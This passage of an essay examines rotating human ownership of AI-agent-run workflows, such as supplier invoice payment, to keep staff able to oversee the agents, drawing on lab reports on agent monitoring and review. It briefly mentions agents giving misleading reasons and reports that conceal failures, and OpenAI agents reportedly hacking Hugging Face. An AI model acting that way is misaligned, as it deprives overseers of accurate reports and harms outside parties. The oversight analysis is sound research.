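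Competition for staff also changes whom the firms involve. A firm whose workers can't leave involves the least skilled most. They gain the most from practice, and the firm pays less for each improvement because wages in the model rise faster at higher skill. At AccComp, that would mean giving most of the practice to Amy, who had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand. Firms that compete for staff may prefer someone like Sue, who had done that work by hand before. Her work is closer to the AI's standard, so involving her reduces output less. A little more skill also raises her future wages by more, which makes the job more appealing to her.

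Competition can also discourage firms from building skill, since a worker may take it to a rival. In one example from the model, one of two identical firms trains its workers fully, while the other doesn't train its workers and later hires from the same pool. The second firm earns about 4% more per worker. A finance department has less reason to fear this if much of what its workflow owners learn is specific to its own suppliers and rules, but the model assumes all skill is portable.

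### What the model leaves out

Singh and colleagues represent skill as a single number for a single task. An employee who calculates quickly but doesn't know that a later step exists could have the same score as a slower colleague who understands the whole workflow. AccComp's most damaging gap was of that kind. They also assume that everyone knows when the AI has failed, so workers in their model never have to notice a wrong payment that looks right.

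The model also leaves out handovers and time spent in another job. In the model, workers lose skill only by letting a working AI do the task, and those who already match the AI keep their skill however little they practise. Research on forgetting suggests that they would not keep it. The model can help a company decide whether to keep people involved, but not whether each owner's turn should last six months or twelve.

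The model leaves out rare, very costly failures, and this is its most important omission for an invoice owner. It assumes every task earns the same revenue, so a failure loses only the revenue from tasks the worker can't complete. In the example above, if the AI failed just 1% of the time in the second period, involving the worker would save about one invoice in 1,000 instead of 24, and the firm would still give up 12, so it should leave her out. But the firm should keep her involved if each invoice she rescued during a failure were worth more than ten times an ordinary one, for example because a key supplier would otherwise stop deliveries.

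## Can rotation work when AI agents do most of the work?

The cost estimates for the invoice workflow assumed that people still spend ten hours a week on it, mostly clearing exceptions. If AI agents, programs that carry out steps on their own, cleared nearly all of those too, the owner would have far less to do and would learn less. AI companies have handed much of their own work to agents, so their experience gives some idea of what is left for a human owner.

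### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of the lines Claude wrote, and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code.

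Another measure covers research as well as code. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic calculated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction on more than 90% of the work. That figure includes the 26%, although Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* could suggest otherwise by describing Claude as collaborating on about 90% of staff's work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records.

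About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checks every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passes about 50 of them to people. Engineers see much more of the agents' work while directing it, but anyone who relied on these safety cases would see only the most alarming parts.

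OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or almost 25 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person worked. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

All these figures come from companies measuring their own products, and a finance department will probably adopt agents more slowly. But suppose agents resolved 38 of the 40 invoice exceptions that arise each week. During a six-month turn, the owner would handle 52 cases herself instead of 1,040. These would be the strangest cases, and she would have few ordinary disputes to compare them with. She would still answer for the results and approve changes to the workflow, but she would rely largely on the agents'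 own reports.

### What Anthropic's staff noticed

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length and analysed how staff used Claude Code, its coding agent. Survey respondents estimated that, on average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

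Many used Claude to work outside their specialism, which could help a rotation by making new owners useful sooner. But some feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code, and with them the ability to supervise Claude. One said that when output came so easily, it got harder "to actually take the time to learn something". A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous in a way only an experienced person would have spotted.

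Staff also asked one another fewer questions, and one of them noticed that junior colleagues came by less often. Similarly, attendance fell in 2026 at the sessions several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI counts this as removing a bottleneck, which is fair, since researchers no longer wait for help. But in a rotation, a former owner keeps up with the workflow by answering her successor's questions, and she would lose touch with it if the successor asked an agent instead.

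Anthropic's study can't show whether anyone's skills had declined, because it relied on people's impressions. The first item on its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name, which may have discouraged people from admitting that they no longer understood their own code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised a different Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The same caution applies to the productivity estimates from August 2025. Anthropic's study also predates much more capable models.

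By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks show that a person can direct work every day and still be out of practice at it. Anthropic chose to publish them, so they aren't evidence of how common the experience is.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) catalogues risks from AI agents at work and classes 21.3% of them as "capability erosion", which includes the loss of skills and of the ability to oversee. A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote about 97% of the scenarios in the catalogue, so the 21.3% figure mostly reflects how often the model generated this kind of risk. Workers who rated a sample of the scenarios found them plausible, but that doesn't show how often they happen.

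### Eight times as much code to review

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but people or software still have to check all that code. If engineers spent as long on review as they did in 2024, each line would get an eighth of the time. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

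Claude now reads proposed changes too. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them and missed the rest. That is useful, because very good engineers had missed the bugs Claude would have caught.

This makes code review less useful as a cheaper alternative to rotation. If one agent writes the changes to the invoice workflow, another checks them, and the colleague who has to approve them only skims because there are eight times as many, she will learn much less about the workflow's rules. The company could instead choose a few changes for people to read closely. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) suggests leaving more to agents where a person can easily spot an error, correct it in time and tolerate its consequences. By that test, a person should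 read any change that affects which bank account receives a payment, while an agent could handle the wording of reminder emails.

Careless review might also make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of their output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that tired reviewers may approve anything that reads fluently, which would reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. They describe this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it.

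### Proposals to rotate the people in charge

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2026 account of how AI is changing its research mentions rotating ownership of workflows to preserve understanding. This is weak evidence about what they do, since both accounts are about the pace of AI progress, companies seldom publish how they divide up jobs, and teams may well rotate informally. Rotation for this purpose is therefore best treated as an idea for AI-run work, not an established lab practice.

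Mitchell and colleagues come close to proposing ownership rotation for work done by AI agents. They would move overseers between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and have them regularly do the underlying work unaided. Employers would also plant known errors in an agent's output, and a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. But this is task rotation, meant mainly to prevent fatigue and over-reliance. An employee could alternate between assisted and unassisted invoice matching for years without learning what happens after the match. The paper bases its recommendations on earlier automation research and does not test them.

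Wu and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, also argue that the competence to review an AI's work "does not persist automatically" and that employers must give staff enough real reviewing and enough exposure to AI failures to maintain it. They note that frequent, well-defined, easily checked work is the easiest to hand to agents, but is also the work that teaches junior staff to judge results. They suggest keeping a record for each workflow of what the agents may do, where people step in, what has gone wrong and how staff's abilities are changing. An outgoing owner could hand this record to her successor.

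### What a useful turn would include

If the owner no longer learns anything from the work, the company has to include training in her turn. For the invoice workflow, four exercises would cover most of what she needs to know.

She should trace a sample of invoices from the supplier's email to the bank payment, choosing most of them at random from those that went through smoothly. She should read the original documents and the logs of what the agents did because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents can give misleading reasons for their actions and write reports that conceal failures. Tracing invoices is more useful for learning the workflow than for finding errors. If 1% of invoices contained a hidden error, a sample of 120 over six months would have about a 70% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹²⁰), and she would still have to recognise it.

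She should also decide some of the mismatches herself, and write down her decision before she sees the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to a view first because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen. When she and the agent disagree, one of them may be wrong or the rule may be ambiguous, and she will learn something by finding out which. For a few of these invoices, she should then prepare the payment with the software off.

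Before approving a change, she should predict its effects. Suppose an agent proposes merging supplier records that share a bank account, to prevent double payments. She lists which of last month's payments the merge would have affected, then tests it on a copy of the system. If it also merges two subsidiaries that are paid through their parent company, and she did not predict that, she has found a gap in her understanding before the change affects real payments.

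Finally, she should diagnose a planted fault. A colleague might stop the copy's exchange rates from updating and leave her to work out why foreign invoices no longer match. The colleague would have to keep the agents away from the fault, or they might repair it before she noticed.

The times in the table are guesses.

| Exercise | Amount each month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trace invoices from email to payment | 20, at 15 minutes each | 5 |
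| Decide mismatches before seeing the agent's answer | 40, at 10 minutes each | 7 |
| Predict the effects of a change | 1 | 2 |
| Diagnose a planted fault | 1 | 4 |

That comes to about 18 hours a month, or 10% of a post, which would cost about €6,200 a year at a salary of €60,000. The scheme with three owners, twelve-month turns and practice days already cost about €5,300, so the total would be €11,500. On the same assumptions about failures as before, the company would break even if a failure cost about €230,000, up from €106,000. The company used to get much of this practice free, because somebody had to clear the exceptions anyway. But ten hours of work a week costs about €15,000 a year, so if the agents save most of that, the company could pay for the exercises out of the saving, provided the agents are cheap.

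Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an owner may have stopped paying attention if she spends less and less time on each approval while approving just as many. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and she was right to trust them. Planted errors help distinguish these cases, since an owner whose trust is justified should still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. An owner who expects this will focus on doing well on the checks, so the results should go to her and whoever trains her, and should not be used in her appraisal.

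### Days without AI and work sent to people on purpose

The simplest alternative is to switch the agents off for a while. This is the most realistic test of whether people could take over, but a full day would be hard to staff. At 2,000 invoices a week, the department receives 400 a day. Processing them at five minutes each would take 33 hours, which is more than four people could do in a working day. The department could manage a batch of 40. Most of those would match without trouble, so staff who have already processed ordinary invoices would find the work dull and repetitive, though it would be good practice for those who haven't.

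Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, suggest a more selective approach in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They think a system that divides work between people and agents should perhaps occasionally accept a little inefficiency and give a person a task that an agent would normally get, purely to maintain the person's skill. For junior staff, the system would track what each person could do, choose tasks slightly beyond that, and provide less AI help as they improved. The researchers prefer this to having people watch an agent work. Experts could be asked to write out their reasons for a judgement or list the ways it might fail. The proposal is a short part of a long paper, which reports no trial of it.

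Choosing tasks this way would make better use of practice time than a day without AI. Someone who had mastered price differences would move on to disputed deliveries. Reducing the help over time also seems wise, because programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less when they had an AI assistant throughout.

However, the system assigns tasks one at a time, so an employee could become good at every step and still not know that a late warehouse record can delay a whole payment run. The system can only choose failures that someone has already imagined or encountered. It also gives her no authority to change anything, so she never has to deal with the results of her own decisions.

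A company could use the proposal to prepare people for their turns, with the system sending the next owner a growing share of the exceptions for three months beforehand. She would then take over with some recent experience and could concentrate on tracing whole cases and predicting the effects of changes. A day without AI towards the end of her turn would show whether she could run the essentials herself. Combining the three methods ought to work better than using any one alone, but the only argument for this is that each covers a weakness in the others.

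### Why not ask the AI?

If an agent can explain a workflow in a minute, a manager might reasonably wonder why anyone needs to remember how it works. In the August 2025 survey, 42% of Anthropic's respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which the company estimates would normally have taken two to three days.

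Mitchell and colleagues reply that people rarely study explanations in detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that they can make people trust a system more than they should. AccComp's accountants could see an explanation by pressing one key, but they seldom looked at it. Sometimes the agent itself will have failed. It would be sensible for the company to keep a second agent from another supplier, but neither agent would be much use if ransomware had locked the records they both read.

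The objection is still partly right, in a way that supports rotation. If an agent's explanations cut the time a new owner needs to learn the workflow from two weeks to one, each change of owner takes two weeks of work instead of three. The new owner can look up which field holds the delivery date, but she needs some knowledge of her own to ask the right question and to notice when the answer makes no sense.

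### Workflows that change between turns

The share of research work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter between February and August 2026, so an owner who finished a turn in February and came back in August would have returned to a different job. In 2025, staff told Anthropic that the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was a "moving target". Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will get used to this as they did with search engines, partly because the agents keep changing too quickly.

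Rapid change in a workflow is a strong reason not to keep former owners away from it for long. Suppose a company replaces half of a workflow's steps every six months, at a steady rate. After a year away, a former owner would recognise only a quarter of the steps. If she came back for a practice day every three months, about 70% would be the same as on her last visit, and a short briefing could cover the rest.

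Some knowledge of a workflow stays useful much longer than knowledge of its steps. The reason for checking the warehouse receipt has stayed the same through several generations of software, and the suppliers who can't wait for their money are probably the same ones as last year. This is most of what someone would need to pay people during an outage. The agents' own steps are likely to change fastest. She doesn't need to remember those when the agents are down, but she does if her job is to check them while they run.

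Rotation therefore suits a workflow such as paying suppliers, whose purpose and rules stay much the same while the company upgrades the AI that runs it. For software that trains an AI model, where the purpose of a step may change within months, one permanent owner and two colleagues who practise regularly would probably be safer.

### Competitors who skip the practice

A company that pays its staff to practise may have to compete with others that don't. Tomašev and colleagues expect competitive markets to put AI agents under pressure to skip expensive safety checks to be cheaper and faster, and they want minimum checks to be compulsory for work such as financial transactions. Their concern is checks on the agents' output, but the same pressure applies to staff practice. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a rival can even hire the people a firm has trained.

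The invoice company faces only mild competitive pressure. The scheme would cost about 3% of six salaries, and a rival that saved that money would win few customers with it. An AI laboratory has more to lose, because a tenth of its engineers' time might determine which company releases a model first. Anthropic writes that companies will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure unless the world finds a way to coordinate.

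Companies sometimes take precautions that slow them down, even when they face competition. In the summer of 2026, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks one kind of training on the models it was preparing to release. But OpenAI was responding to a very public failure, and no such event prompts a company to act when its staff gradually stop understanding a workflow.

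A rule that applied to every competitor would remove the disadvantage, as the seven-shift minimum does for American nuclear plants. If the rule set a minimum number of hours, compliance would be easy to inspect, but an owner could meet it just by signing reports. A test that required her to diagnose an unannounced fault would be harder to fake but much more expensive to enforce.

Managers can deal with one part of the problem, output targets that discourage careful checking, without waiting for a regulator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping these targets. An invoice owner whose bonus depends on how many invoices the agents clear each week has a good reason to skip all four exercises.
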